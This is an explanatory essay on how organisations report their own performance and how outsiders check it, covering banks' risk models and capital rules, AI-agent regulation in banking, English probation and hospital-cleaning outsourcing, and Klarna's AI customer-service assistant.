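It takes a long time for repayments to expose a bad estimate. If the true probability is 1% and the bank has 100 such borrowers who default independently of one another, it will see no defaults in about 37 years out of 100. To tell whether 0.5% was too low, a supervisor needs many loans, several years of data or another bank's opinion of the same borrower.

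### Testing the estimates

Germany introduced the model-based approach in stages, so banks there were making loans under the old and new rules at the same time. Behn, Haselmann and Vig used detailed loan records to compare the two groups of loans in *The limits of model-based regulation* (2014, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022). They found that the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, so a bank with 1,000 borrowers would see five to ten more defaults a year than its models predicted. They also found that loans made under the new approach had higher default and loss rates, yet carried lower risk weights.

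The financial crisis would not easily explain all of this error, because the estimates went wrong only where they lowered the bank's capital requirement. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related study of the German credit register, found no such error in the estimates for loans that stayed under the traditional approach. The crisis could still have produced some of the error, since a model built on data from good years will underpredict defaults in bad ones.

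The interest rates are even harder to explain as an honest mistake. Banks charged more for loans made under the model-based approach, although the reported estimates made those loans look safer. The simplest explanation is that the bankers who set the rates knew about risk that the regulatory estimates left out. Germany did not assign loans to the two approaches at random, so banks may have moved certain kinds of business first, which could account for some of the difference.

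American syndicated loans allow a cleaner comparison because several banks share one loan and each estimates the same borrower's probability of default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. This held after they accounted for each bank's usual level of optimism. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to dispute. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained loan prices less well, which suggests that they contained less information.

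In their 2014 working paper, Plosser and Santos put the largest gap between banks' estimates, averaged over a loan portfolio, at one percentage point. For the Ostler loan, that is the gap between the top and bottom rows of the table, worth about $280,000 of capital. This is the extreme case, so most banks would have saved much less.

Banks can also disagree without cheating. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks and found that their default estimates for the same loans differed widely, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically high or low. This looks more like noise than a general plan to understate risk. It is still compatible with the result of Plosser and Santos, who looked for changes in banks' estimates when capital runs short. A bank that understates risk only at those times will not necessarily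 look optimistic on average.

### Trading risk and a penalty that may be too small

Banks also report the risk of the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. The usual measure is value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Banks can check this figure sooner than a default estimate, because they compare it with their actual gain or loss every day. A loss larger than the figure counts as an exception. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

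Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found substantially more exceptions in the quarter after a bank's equity capital fell. Their first draft, from 2014, reported three times as many exceptions after a fall of one standard deviation. Bad markets might both reduce capital and cause exceptions, so the researchers also used a jump in the expected benefit of under-reporting that the Basel rules create. That test supported the view that banks were under-reporting risk to save capital.

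The capital rule in Begley and colleagues' slides shows why a bank might risk underreporting its risk. The capital requirement is value-at-risk multiplied by a factor k. This factor is 3.00 with up to four exceptions in the past year, rises to 3.40 at five and reaches 4.00 at ten.

Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk is $100 million, so an honest report requires $300 million of capital. The bank reports $70 million and holds $210 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it will have about 13 exceptions over the next year, which raises the multiplier k to 4.00. The bank must then hold 4 × $70 million, or $280 million, which is still less than an honest report would have required, and it held much less while the exceptions were accumulating. Because the multiplier can rise by no more than a third, it alone cannot deter a bank from understating its risk by more than a quarter. A supervisor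 would have to do more, such as making the bank fix the model or withdrawing permission to use it.

Supervisors sometimes impose the penalty. After tariffs shook markets in the second quarter of 2025, the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions more in capital because of its exceptions, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. This does not show that the bank deliberately understated its risk, since a model built in good faith can also fail when prices suddenly move more than they have for years. Still, under-reporting was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under stress, and *Is bank risk under-reported?*, a 2015 column for the World Economic Forum, concluded that banks' own risk measures are least informative when accuracy matters most.

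In all these studies, economists found the errors by comparing many banks or many years, often in records that regulators already held. Meanwhile, shareholders had benefited from lower capital requirements. They also bore the first losses when loans failed, but with less capital in the bank, more of any large loss would have fallen on creditors, deposit insurers or taxpayers.

### The defence of internal models

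Fixed weights also distort lending. If every company loan requires the same capital, a bank has reason to favour the riskier ones, which pay more interest. Basing capital on modelled risk should correct this, and to some extent it did. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability* found that German banks on the model-based approach adjusted their lending more closely to estimated default risk than banks on the traditional one. However, the estimates these banks used were too low.

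A bank may also know things about a borrower that no regulator's table could include. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues used confidential reports to the Federal Reserve to study disagreement among banks in the same syndicate. Loans carried higher interest where banks disagreed more, and this disagreement came partly from private information and partly from differences in models and incentives. Forcing every bank to use the same number would remove some real knowledge along with the bias.

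Outside ratings were not obviously a better source. The borrower usually chooses and pays the rating agency, much as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors. A bank at least loses its own money if a borrower doesn't repay.

The stronger argument for internal models is that supervisors can improve them. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank inspected internal models at 65 banks and required thousands of corrections. Its review raised the risk-weighted assets under those models by about €275 billion, or 12%. So the public check worked, but it took specialists years of visits and came long after supervisors had approved the models.

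In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, Behn and colleagues argued that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than further refinements to model-based ones. Their evidence makes a stronger case for limiting the models than for abolishing them, because they did not test what banks would have done under a new set of simple rules.

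### The output floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee chose to limit them with an output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The floor applies to the whole bank, not to each loan. For a bank whose only loan was Ostler's, with a standard weight of 100%, the floor would be $7.25 million of risk-weighted assets, or $580,000 of capital. An estimate of 1% would still let the bank hold $740,000 instead of $800,000. An estimate of 0.5% would give $560,000, but the bank would have to hold $580,000 because of the floor. Lowering the estimate below about 0.55% would not reduce the required capital any further.

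The floor caps how much a bank can gain from a false figure, without anyone having to prove that it is false. But it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. A bank can still understate risk until it reaches the floor, and a bank already at the floor has little reason to keep improving its models.

Countries are adopting it slowly. The European Union began at 50% in January 2025 and set 55% for 2026, with annual steps up to 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the floor for the Ostler loan is only $440,000 and does not bind. A bank's own model can also lower the floor that is meant to restrain it. Until the end of 2032, an EU bank may calculate the floor using a standard weight of 65% for a company without an outside rating if it estimates the company's default probability at 0.5% or less.

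Britain is due to start in January 2027 and reach the full level in 2030. Canada started earlier, but its regulator postponed further increases indefinitely in February 2025, leaving the level at 67.5%. Large American banks already face a stricter limit, because a 2010 law requires them to calculate their capital requirement both ways and meet the higher one. American regulators proposed in 2023 to end the use of internal models for credit risk, but they did not adopt that version.

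### Rules for suppliers and rules for models

Capital models are only one kind of work that banks do for themselves. For the rest, regulators have one set of rules about outside suppliers and another about models, and an AI agent can fall outside both.

American guidance from 2023 asks banks to keep an inventory of all their outside suppliers and partners, assess them before signing and supervise them afterwards, most closely where a failure could do serious harm. On September 11, 2026, regulators proposed a looser replacement. Banks could leave low-risk suppliers out of the inventory, and examiners would give weight to a bank's reasonable judgment about risk, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A bank would still be liable for what suppliers do when they carry out the bank's regulated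 activities. The agencies later extended the comment period to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance stays in place until they finish.

Banks had complained about the existing system. *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a report from the Consumer Bankers Association, says their concerns include inconsistent examinations and uncertainty about how far down the chain a bank must supervise its suppliers' suppliers.

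Guidance on models applies whether a bank builds a model or buys it. In April 2026 the agencies replaced their 2011 version with a new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They ask banks to test models, compare their output with what later happened and let qualified people with enough independence challenge them. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly, and they tell banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

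Both sets of guidance are non-binding, and under the model guidance, supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law, but on August 27, 2026, two of the three agencies adopted a rule setting standards for when examiners may issue formal criticisms. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes the rule as a higher bar. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap such policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

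Examiners have since received some help with AI agents. On November 4 the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence" after an executive order. The OCC suggests judging a system by the harm it could do instead of by its sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may deserve more attention than an advanced one that only drafts documents. The framework's topics include testing, human review, suppliers and independent challenge. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that it creates no new expectations for banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has also issued a guide with questions that examiners may ask about AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*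 (2026).

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding and has applied since January 2025. Some of its duties exist because a technology supplier is outside the bank. The bank must keep a register of its contracts with such suppliers, include certain terms in them and, for important functions, plan how to leave the supplier and secure the right to inspect it. EU authorities can also oversee the most critical suppliers directly. Other duties, such as managing technology risks, testing systems and reporting major incidents, apply to the bank's own systems too.

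Suppose Ostler's bank pays a vendor whose staff read borrowers' quarterly accounts and flag any company that has broken its loan terms. The bank cancels the contract and gives the work to an agent that runs on a purchased model.

| Source of the duty | With the vendor | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| US third-party guidance | Covers the vendor and its review work | Covers the model's supplier, but not the bank's review work |
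| US model guidance | Covers any conventional statistical model the bank buys for the work | Leaves the agent out |
| DORA's supplier rules | Apply only if the vendor provides a digital service | Apply to the supplier of the model |
| DORA's rules on the bank's own systems | Apply to the systems the bank uses | Apply to the agent as well |
| Banking and consumer law | The bank remains responsible | The bank remains responsible |

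In the United States, a bank that replaces its vendor with an AI agent no longer has a supplier whose reading of the accounts it is supposed to monitor. It must still assess the model's supplier, but that company is unlikely to accept liability for a missed breach. If a large bank had replaced the vendor with an ordinary statistical model, it would have been expected to validate that model under the non-binding model guidance. That expectation does not apply to an agent, though an examiner may still ask how the bank tests it.

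A European bank could end up with more duties than before. DORA's rules on technology suppliers would normally cover access to a model over the internet, but they may not have covered the old contract, because people who read accounts are not necessarily technology suppliers. The rules deal mainly with security and continuity of service, so complying with them would not necessarily reveal that an agent kept missing breaches.

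The syndicated-loan studies suggest a way for examiners to look for such errors. Several banks often receive the same accounts from one borrower, so a supervisor could compare which breaches each bank flagged. If one bank's agent regularly found fewer, the supervisor would know which bank to examine. The comparison would be less useful if the other banks' agents ran on the same model, because they would probably miss the same breaches.

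## Probation and hospital cleaning in England: public services in and out of house

Probation officers in England and Wales supervise people who have left prison or are serving a sentence in the community. They judge how dangerous each person is, enforce the terms of the sentence and try to prevent reoffending. Private companies took over most of this work in 2015, and the government took it back in June 2021. The same inspectorate examined the companies and then the public service that replaced them, so probation is one of the few cases of insourcing with an outside record of quality from before and after the change.

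English hospitals decide for themselves whether to employ cleaners or hire a contractor, so researchers can compare the two arrangements in the same years.

### Paying companies for less crime

In 2014 the Ministry of Justice replaced 35 public probation trusts with a new public body, the National Probation Service, and 21 Community Rehabilitation Companies. The National Probation Service supervised the offenders who posed the highest risk, and the companies supervised the rest. Eight mainly private suppliers took over the companies in February 2015 under contracts due to run to 2021–22. The Ministry hoped the companies would find new ways to reduce reoffending, so it specified little in the contracts about how they should supervise offenders.

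The National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019) describes three kinds of payment to the companies. They earned one fee for completing specified activities, such as running the unpaid work that courts impose as a punishment, and another when the public service used their programmes. They also gained or lost money depending on how reoffending in their area compared with 2011.

The first kind of payment soon fell short. The Ministry had modelled a 2% drop in the volume of paid activity, but by mid-2017 volumes were between 16% and 48% below what it had expected, partly because courts were passing fewer community sentences. The Ministry had also assumed that 20% of the companies' costs were fixed, but the companies reported an average of 77%. Suppose a company expected £100 million in income and the same in costs, and a 30% fall in volumes cut its income to £70 million. If 20%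 of its costs were fixed, they would fall to £76 million and the company would lose £6 million. If 77% were fixed, they would fall only to £93 million and it would lose £23 million. The Ministry changed the contracts in 2017 to allow for the higher fixed costs, but 14 companies still expected to lose money.

Payment by results could not fill the gap, because reoffending figures took two years to arrive and depended on housing, jobs and drug treatment that the companies did not control. The two official measures also moved in opposite directions. Between 2011 and March 2017, the share of offenders who reoffended fell by 2.5 percentage points, but those who reoffended committed 22% more offences each.

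Courts could also order offenders to take part in rehabilitation activities. The Ministry paid no separate fee for these and assumed that the companies would recover the cost through payment by results. A company therefore had to spend money immediately for a payment that might come two years later, or not at all if, for example, the offender lost his flat. Inspectors found that the activities were of poor quality.

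### Why the contracts ended early

The Ministry's contract checks were weak. By September 2018 the companies were meeting an average of 9 of their 17 quarterly targets, while the public service met 16 of its 17. The Ministry could deduct money for poor performance, and between July 2015 and March 2018 it raised about £11.7 million in penalties on contracts worth more than £2 billion in total. It applied only £4.1 million and waived the rest or let the companies reinvest it.

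Vague contracts made it harder to do more. The Ministry's own review judged that the contracts did not adequately describe five high-risk services, including contact with offenders and managers' oversight of staff. Inspectors found that companies were supervising many people by telephone and missing signs that those people had become more dangerous, which was poor probation work but not clearly a breach of contract. *HMIP says TR is “irredeemably flawed”*, a page from the probation workers' union Napo, quotes the inspectorate's view that it had proved "well-nigh impossible to reduce probation services to a set of contractual requirements".

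The Ministry also could not easily threaten to switch suppliers. In five contract areas it had received only one acceptable bid, and in the early years the contracts were too expensive to cancel. By March 2018 the companies, which had expected a combined profit of £269 million, were forecasting a loss of £294 million. The Ministry feared that several would collapse at once. In July 2018 it announced that it would end the contracts in December 2020, 14 months early, and planned to buy the work again under better contracts.

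In February 2019 Working Links, which owned three of the companies, went into administration, and the Ministry moved their staff and services to another company. The next month the chief inspector, Glenys Stacey, condemned the whole arrangement. According to *The Transforming Rehabilitation model for probation service is irredeemably flawed*, a release from HM Inspectorate of Probation, eight of the ten companies inspected that year had received the lowest rating for delivering supervision. In May the government changed its mind and decided to move all supervision of offenders into the public service, a change that a committee of MPs called "well overdue" in a summary reposted as *Early message to new justice secretary* (2019). More than 7,000 company staff joined the new Probation Service in June 2021. HM Prison & Probation Service (HMPPS), an agency of the Ministry, runs it.

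The companies' owners covered part of the cost of the failure through their losses. Taxpayers also paid, because the Ministry spent at least £467 million more than the original terms required on trying to rescue the contracts and then ending them. No contract provided compensation for the victims of offenders a company had supervised badly.

### The checks that ended and the checks that remained

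The fees, penalties and reoffending payments for supervision ended with the contracts. If a region now performs badly, the Ministry cannot withhold its money or bring in a rival firm. HMPPS still sets targets and audits case files, but these are no longer outside checks because the agency is checking its own work.

Its auditors have not been especially lenient with their colleagues. They rated the overall delivery of supervision "amber/red" (below good standards in some respects) from 2021–22 to 2023–24. One reason may be that inspectors examine similar files and publish what they find, much as Gujarat's auditors became more truthful when somebody might repeat their readings. There is more reason to doubt the figures that managers report. The National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025) describes a Ministry exercise which found that one published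 measure, the timeliness of risk plans in reports on people recalled to prison, had overstated performance by about 16 percentage points.

The public checks remained in place. HM Inspectorate of Probation reads case files, interviews staff and publishes its judgments. The National Audit Office examines government spending for Parliament, and committees of MPs question the officials responsible. HMPPS cannot dismiss any of these bodies, and none of them needed a contract with a private company to do its job.

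But they cannot impose financial penalties. HMPPS's *A Response to HM Inspectorate of Probation* (2026), its action plan for London, explains that when the inspectorate reports on a region, HMPPS must publish a plan that accepts, partly accepts or rejects each recommendation. Bad publicity and questions in Parliament may worry a minister, but they do not take money from a regional office the way a penalty took money from a company.

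HMPPS still buys some services, such as help with housing and debt, so it keeps some contract checks. In 2023 it audited a sample of cases from these services and found that some suppliers had overstated offenders' progress.

### Ratings and targets before and after

Under the old system, the public service did better than the companies. In the first full round of ratings, reported in HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Chief inspector*, five of the seven public divisions were rated "Good", but only one of the 21 companies was. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the public divisions supervised different offenders and did not depend on the same payments. The companies also improved in places, with three rated "Good" in a later set of nine ratings, according to HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Annual probation report*.

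After the return to public control, the results became worse than the combined results had been before.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall inspection ratings | 6 of 28 services "Good", 21 "Requires improvement", 1 "Inadequate" (first full round) | 11 of 19 local units "Requires improvement", 8 "Inadequate" (2025–26) |
| Cases with an adequate assessment of the risk of harm | 60% (2018–19) | 28% (2024) |
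| Cases with enough support from services such as drug treatment and housing | 46% (2018–19) | 28% (2024) |
| Targets met | Companies 53%, public service 94% (September 2018) | 50% (2021–22), 26% (2024–25) |

The recent ratings come from HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Annual Report 2026* (2026). They cover local units in only three regions, whereas the earlier ones covered whole companies and divisions. The number of targets also rose, from 16 in the first year of the unified service to 27 in 2024–25. The case figures are more comparable because the National Audit Office used the same regions in both periods, though it warns that the inspectors had changed their methods. Such a change could easily move a result by a few points, but it probably does not explain a fall of 32 points in the share of adequate risk assessments.

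Other inspections also found poor results. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *National Inspection* (2025) covered 165 cases from all 12 regions and found that the services delivered did enough to keep people safe in only 18% of them. In the inspectorate's *National findings* (2026), published on September 24, inspectors saw stronger leadership and some improvement, but in too many cases the work still fell short of the standard needed to protect the public. They also criticised targets that put following procedures ahead of the quality of the work. Inspectors had once complained that the companies cared more about contractual targets than about offenders' needs, so the problem of rewarding what is easy to count continued after the contracts were abolished.

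### Staff shortages, the pandemic and sentencing

These figures do not show that insourcing made probation worse, because nearly all the companies' work moved on the same day, leaving no regions with their old contracts to compare against. Wales moved its supervision into the public service earlier, in December 2019, but the pandemic began three months later and spoiled that comparison.

A staff shortage is the most convincing rival explanation, and it began before the return. In August 2018, 11% of the public service's posts were vacant, and 20% in London. The unified service inherited that shortage and the companies' shortages. The number of qualified probation officers rose from 4,457 in June 2021 to 5,636 in March 2025, but the target number rose faster, and the vacancy rate grew from 14% in September 2021 to 21%. More of the officers were also new to the job.

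Probation staff's work had become harder. The total number of people under supervision hardly changed, but the share in the community who posed a high or very high risk of serious harm, whom only qualified officers may supervise, rose from 12% to 22%. In 2024 HMPPS found that it needed about 5,400 more staff for supervision than it had estimated, and the National Audit Office calculates that the service had been running with only about half the staff required. MPs doubt that HMPPS has a reliable estimate of the staff it needs even now. The Public Accounts Committee asks in *Efficiency and resilience of the Probation Service* (2026) when workloads will fall to an acceptable level.

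The pandemic closed probation offices, replaced home visits with telephone calls and left a backlog of unpaid work. In 2024–25, 63% of offenders finished their unpaid work within a year, against a target of 75%. The reoffending rate for adults on probation rose from 31% in the spring of 2021 to 36% in the summer of 2023, but the pandemic had made the 2021 figure unusually low.

Sentencing and prison policy added to the pressure on the Probation Service. Courts gave fewer community sentences, which helps explain why a larger share of the remaining caseload was high-risk. Prisons ran short of space, so the government released more than 13,000 people early between October 2023 and June 2024. The Probation Service had to supervise them without extra resources. To cope, in April 2024 it began suspending most contact in the last third of many offenders' supervision after prison.

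Insourcing contributed to the staffing problem. Merging 21 companies with a public service unsettled people, and the National Audit Office attributes the loss of experience partly to the merger and partly to the original split. Still, keeping the contracts would not have preserved the results of 2018, because the companies were running out of money. Most likely, shortages and harder cases caused much of the decline and two reorganisations made them worse. The loss of financial penalties probably mattered little, since the Ministry had seldom used them.

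A comparison with services for children also points to staffing. Local councils lead youth justice services in England and Wales, and the same inspectorate rates them. Of the 19 it reported on in 2025–26, it rated four "Outstanding", eight "Good" and seven "Requires improvement". The inspectors credited stable teams and manageable caseloads. Since public bodies supervise children fairly well, it is hard to blame public employment for the state of adult probation. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because children differ from adults and the inspectors use different standards for them.

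### Why a contractor may cut the wrong costs

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, offer an explanation of when a government should do work itself. They begin with an incomplete contract and let the person running the service spend effort on two things, reducing costs and improving quality. Some ways of reducing costs also harm quality. If e is the effort spent on reducing costs, c(e) the saving and b(e) the harm, the contractor keeps going until one more pound of effort saves only one more pound:

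c′(e) = 1.

The public would want him to stop earlier, when

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1.

The contractor ignores the harm, b, because somebody else suffers it while he keeps the saving. A public employee needs the government's approval to make the same saving, and the government considers both the saving and the harm. But the employee gains less from a good idea than the contractor does, because his employer can use much of it without him.

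Suppose each of three ideas takes £40,000 of effort to develop. A contractor who improves quality must persuade the government to pay more, and the two split the gain equally. An in-house employee can expect a quarter of any net gain.

| Idea | Net value to the public | Contractor's reward | Employee's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves £100,000 and harms nobody | £60,000 | £100,000, so he does it | £25,000, so he doesn't |
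| Saves £100,000 but does £80,000 of harm | −£20,000 | £100,000, so he does it | £5,000, so he doesn't |
| Improves quality by £100,000 | £60,000 | £50,000, so he does it | £25,000, so he doesn't |

On these invented numbers, the contractor is the better choice in two cases and the employee in one. The argument therefore favours in-house provision where saving money can do serious harm that a contract cannot prevent and where new ideas matter less, rather than in general. Hart and colleagues applied it to prisons, where a private operator might save money by hiring worse guards.

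Probation fits the second row well. Supervising someone by telephone costs less than meeting them, and the contracts did not clearly forbid it. In a speech published by HM Inspectorate of Probation (2019), the new chief inspector, Justin Russell, said that the companies had scored better than the public service on their premises but much worse on supervising cases. Supervision is harder to check than premises, because it takes a trained reader of case files to tell whether an officer has missed a threat to, for example, an offender's former wife.

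The theory explains innovation less well. Under it, the companies should have had more reason than public employees to improve quality, but only two of the 21 delivered the computer systems they had promised, and auditors found little innovation overall. This was partly due to a long delay in the Ministry's own link between the systems and partly to a lack of money. Russell blamed the funding method for leaving the companies "critically short" of resources.

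Lack of money also weakens the evidence for the second row, because public services also cut quality when they are short of staff. In 2024–25 an average of 46 of the 108 local probation units were not delivering all the supervision they were supposed to. About 17,000 sentences expired between April 2021 and March 2025 before the offender had started a required programme, and nobody kept a profit from these cuts in quality. The incentive described in the theory probably did affect the companies, but we cannot tell from probation how much of the harm that incentive caused.

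### Cleaning hospital wards

Hospitals are a better test because many used contractors while others, in the same health service and under the same national rules, employed their own cleaners. A cleaning contract can specify hours, products and how often floors must be mopped, but it is harder for a contract to ensure that a cleaner wipes the underside of a bed rail properly when nobody is looking.

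Toffolutti, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence*, compared 126 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, between 2010 and 2014. MRSA is a bacterium that resists many antibiotics and can be deadly if it enters the blood. The 51 trusts that outsourced their cleaning had 2.28 cases per 100,000 days that patients spent in hospital, compared with 1.46 in the 75 trusts that employed their own cleaners. The trusts that outsourced also had fewer cleaners per bed, their patients thought the wards were less clean, and their staff were less satisfied with the supply of hand-washing facilities. Outsourcing saved money, but the cost comparison left out the cost of treating the infections.

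*Cheap and Dirty* (Elkomy, Cookson and Jones, 2019), which covers 130 trusts from 2010–11 to 2013–14, also found that private contractors were cheaper than in-house cleaners but that hospitals using them were dirtier. The two studies cover largely the same hospitals in the same years, so the second is a useful check on the first team's methods but adds little new evidence.

Both results match what Hart and colleagues would expect from a contractor, but the result on infections is less certain. Trusts chose whether to outsource, and those that did may have been larger, had older buildings or treated sicker patients. Statistical controls can adjust only for measured differences. Infections also depend on hand-washing, antibiotic use and how carefully nurses handle drips, so the finding that outsourced wards seemed dirtier is easier to connect to the cleaners.

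The first study's title therefore overstates its evidence, and even if outsourcing caused the whole difference, it would not necessarily be a bad bargain. At the two rates, a hospital with 800 occupied beds, or 292,000 patient-days a year, would have about 4.3 infections a year with its own cleaners and 6.7 with a contractor. If outsourcing saved a hypothetical £200,000 a year, the 2.4 extra infections would have to cost about £83,000 each on average to cancel the saving. Treatment alone might well cost less than that, but some patients die, and a fair comparison has to count their deaths too.

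No hospital could have found this difference in its own records, because two or three extra cases in a year can easily be chance. The researchers could see it because every trust had to report its MRSA bloodstream infections to the national authorities, whoever did the cleaning. This is the most useful kind of public check for judging insourcing, because it measures the same thing for in-house and contracted cleaning and continues after a contract ends.

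### Work that nobody inspected

Until 2025 no independent inspector examined the probation system's approved premises, which are hostels for people who may pose a serious risk after leaving prison. When HM Inspectorate of Probation began to inspect them, its first 11 reports rated two "Outstanding", six "Good" and three "Requires improvement". Some of the good hostels had presumably been good for years, but before then a minister had to rely on the people running the system to find out which ones.

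An inspectorate can survive and still become less useful for comparing past and present performance. In October 2025 HM Inspectorate of Probation paused its usual inspections of adult probation for a programme focused on public protection, in which it gave the regions no overall ratings. It is consulting until December 13, 2026, on whether to keep such ratings, and the options in its *Consultation on the future use of overall one-word ratings* include a report card and a mainly written account. A regional manager may learn much more from a written account about what to fix, but it would make it harder for anyone else to tell whether the public service is doing better than the companies did.

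## Klarna's customer service: an AI assistant in place of outsourced agents

Klarna is a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later. In early 2024, it gave two-thirds of its customer service chats to an AI assistant built with OpenAI. People working for outside vendors had handled those chats before. Nearly everything known about how well the assistant performed comes from Klarna, and no inspectorate publishes ratings of its customer service.

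Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's co-founder and chief executive, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company employed no customer service agents and bought the service from large providers. It had needed about 3,000 agents on average, and the assistant reduced that to a little more than 2,000. Klarna therefore took part of the work in-house and kept buying the rest.

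### How buyers check a call centre

A company that outsources customer service usually pays by the hour, minute or conversation, and the contract sets targets for the vendor. A common target is to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Others cover customer satisfaction in follow-up surveys and how many customers have to get in touch again about the same problem. A vendor that misses a target may lose a few per cent of its monthly fee, or the contract if it keeps missing it.

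Evaluators also score a sample of recorded calls and chats, because speed and survey scores don't measure whether an agent gave the right answer. They check, for example, whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity and explained a late fee correctly. The vendor's own supervisors often do most of the scoring. A careful buyer scores some of those conversations again, for the same reason that engineers repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

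Evaluators score only a small sample of each agent's conversations. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 agents who each give a wrong answer in one conversation out of 100, and evaluators score five conversations per agent each month. In a given month, they will find no errors for about 95% of the agents. Across all 5,000 scored conversations, they will find about 50 errors, which is enough to estimate the vendor's error rate fairly well. An AI assistant is easier to sample because one system answers every customer, so all 5,000 scores describe it. But if it misunderstands a rule about refunds, it will probably misinform every customer who asks about that rule.

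These contracts can also reward the wrong things, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict. A vendor paid per conversation earns more when a customer has to come back, and an agent whose bonus depends on speed has a reason to end a chat before solving the problem.

Klarna's contracts with its vendors are private, but its *Annual Report 2025*, signed in February 2026, describes how it supervises them. Klarna reviews performance figures with the vendors' managers every week and visits their sites at least once a year to check satisfaction scores, security and working conditions. After a phone call or chat, it asks customers whether their problem was solved and how satisfied they were. The chapters on suppliers and customers give no target scores, sample sizes or penalties. They cover 2025, so Klarna may have checked its vendors differently before it introduced the assistant.

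### The launch figures

In February 2024, Klarna announced the results of its AI assistant's first month, in a release that FF News carried as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in less than 2 minutes, down from 11, and were about as satisfied as with human agents. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, which Klarna took as a sign that the assistant solved problems more accurately.

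Klarna measured all of this itself. It also estimated that the assistant would save it $40 million that year. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that this was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for vendors and what it now expected to pay them.

The assistant probably got the easier questions. It handled two-thirds of the chats but reduced the need for agents by less than a quarter. Some of that gap may come from phone calls, which the assistant did not take over. But 2.3 million conversations shared among 700 agents would be more than 150 each per working day, or about one every three minutes. An agent can handle several chats at once, but that rate still suggests that many of these chats were short and simple.

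An AI assistant's satisfaction score can be misleading if it handles easier questions than human agents do. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 70% of those with hard ones, and two-thirds of questions are easy. The agents' average is 83%. The assistant then takes over the easy questions and satisfies 80% of those customers. Its score is close to the agents' old average and above their new one, which is 70% because they now handle only hard questions. But the agents had satisfied 90% of customers with easy questions, so overall satisfaction has fallen to 77%.

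The fall in repeat inquiries is also ambiguous, because a customer who gives up does not ask again.

Klarna could have found out by sending a random 1% of the assistant's chats, or 23,000 a month, to the human agents it still had. By Klarna's arithmetic, about seven agents could handle that many. If one customer in ten answered the survey, the agents' satisfaction score on those chats would be accurate to within about two percentage points. Klarna may have run such a test, but its launch figures did not include the results of one.

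### The change of course in 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight in organising customer service and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO* reported that the company had begun recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. Payment Expert (2025) reported that the new agents were not full-time employees. In September Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had "probably over indexed" on cutting costs with AI and had spent six months correcting course (Reuters, *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025).

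The figure of 700 was an estimate of how much less labour Klarna needed, and the agents worked for its vendors, so Klarna could not have dismissed them. The vendors may have dismissed some agents and moved others to different clients. Even so, a simpler story spread in which Klarna fired 700 employees, regretted it and gave up on AI. In August 2026, Chum (2026) still used the first part as a headline, *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees").

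Klarna's own workforce did shrink, which helps explain the confusion. It fell from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive, and Klarna attributed part of the decline to AI. Siemiatkowski told CBS News in early 2024 that the company was shrinking because it did not replace people who left. Klarna had also cut about 800 jobs in 2022, when investors became more cautious, but he said none of those jobs belonged to customer service agents.

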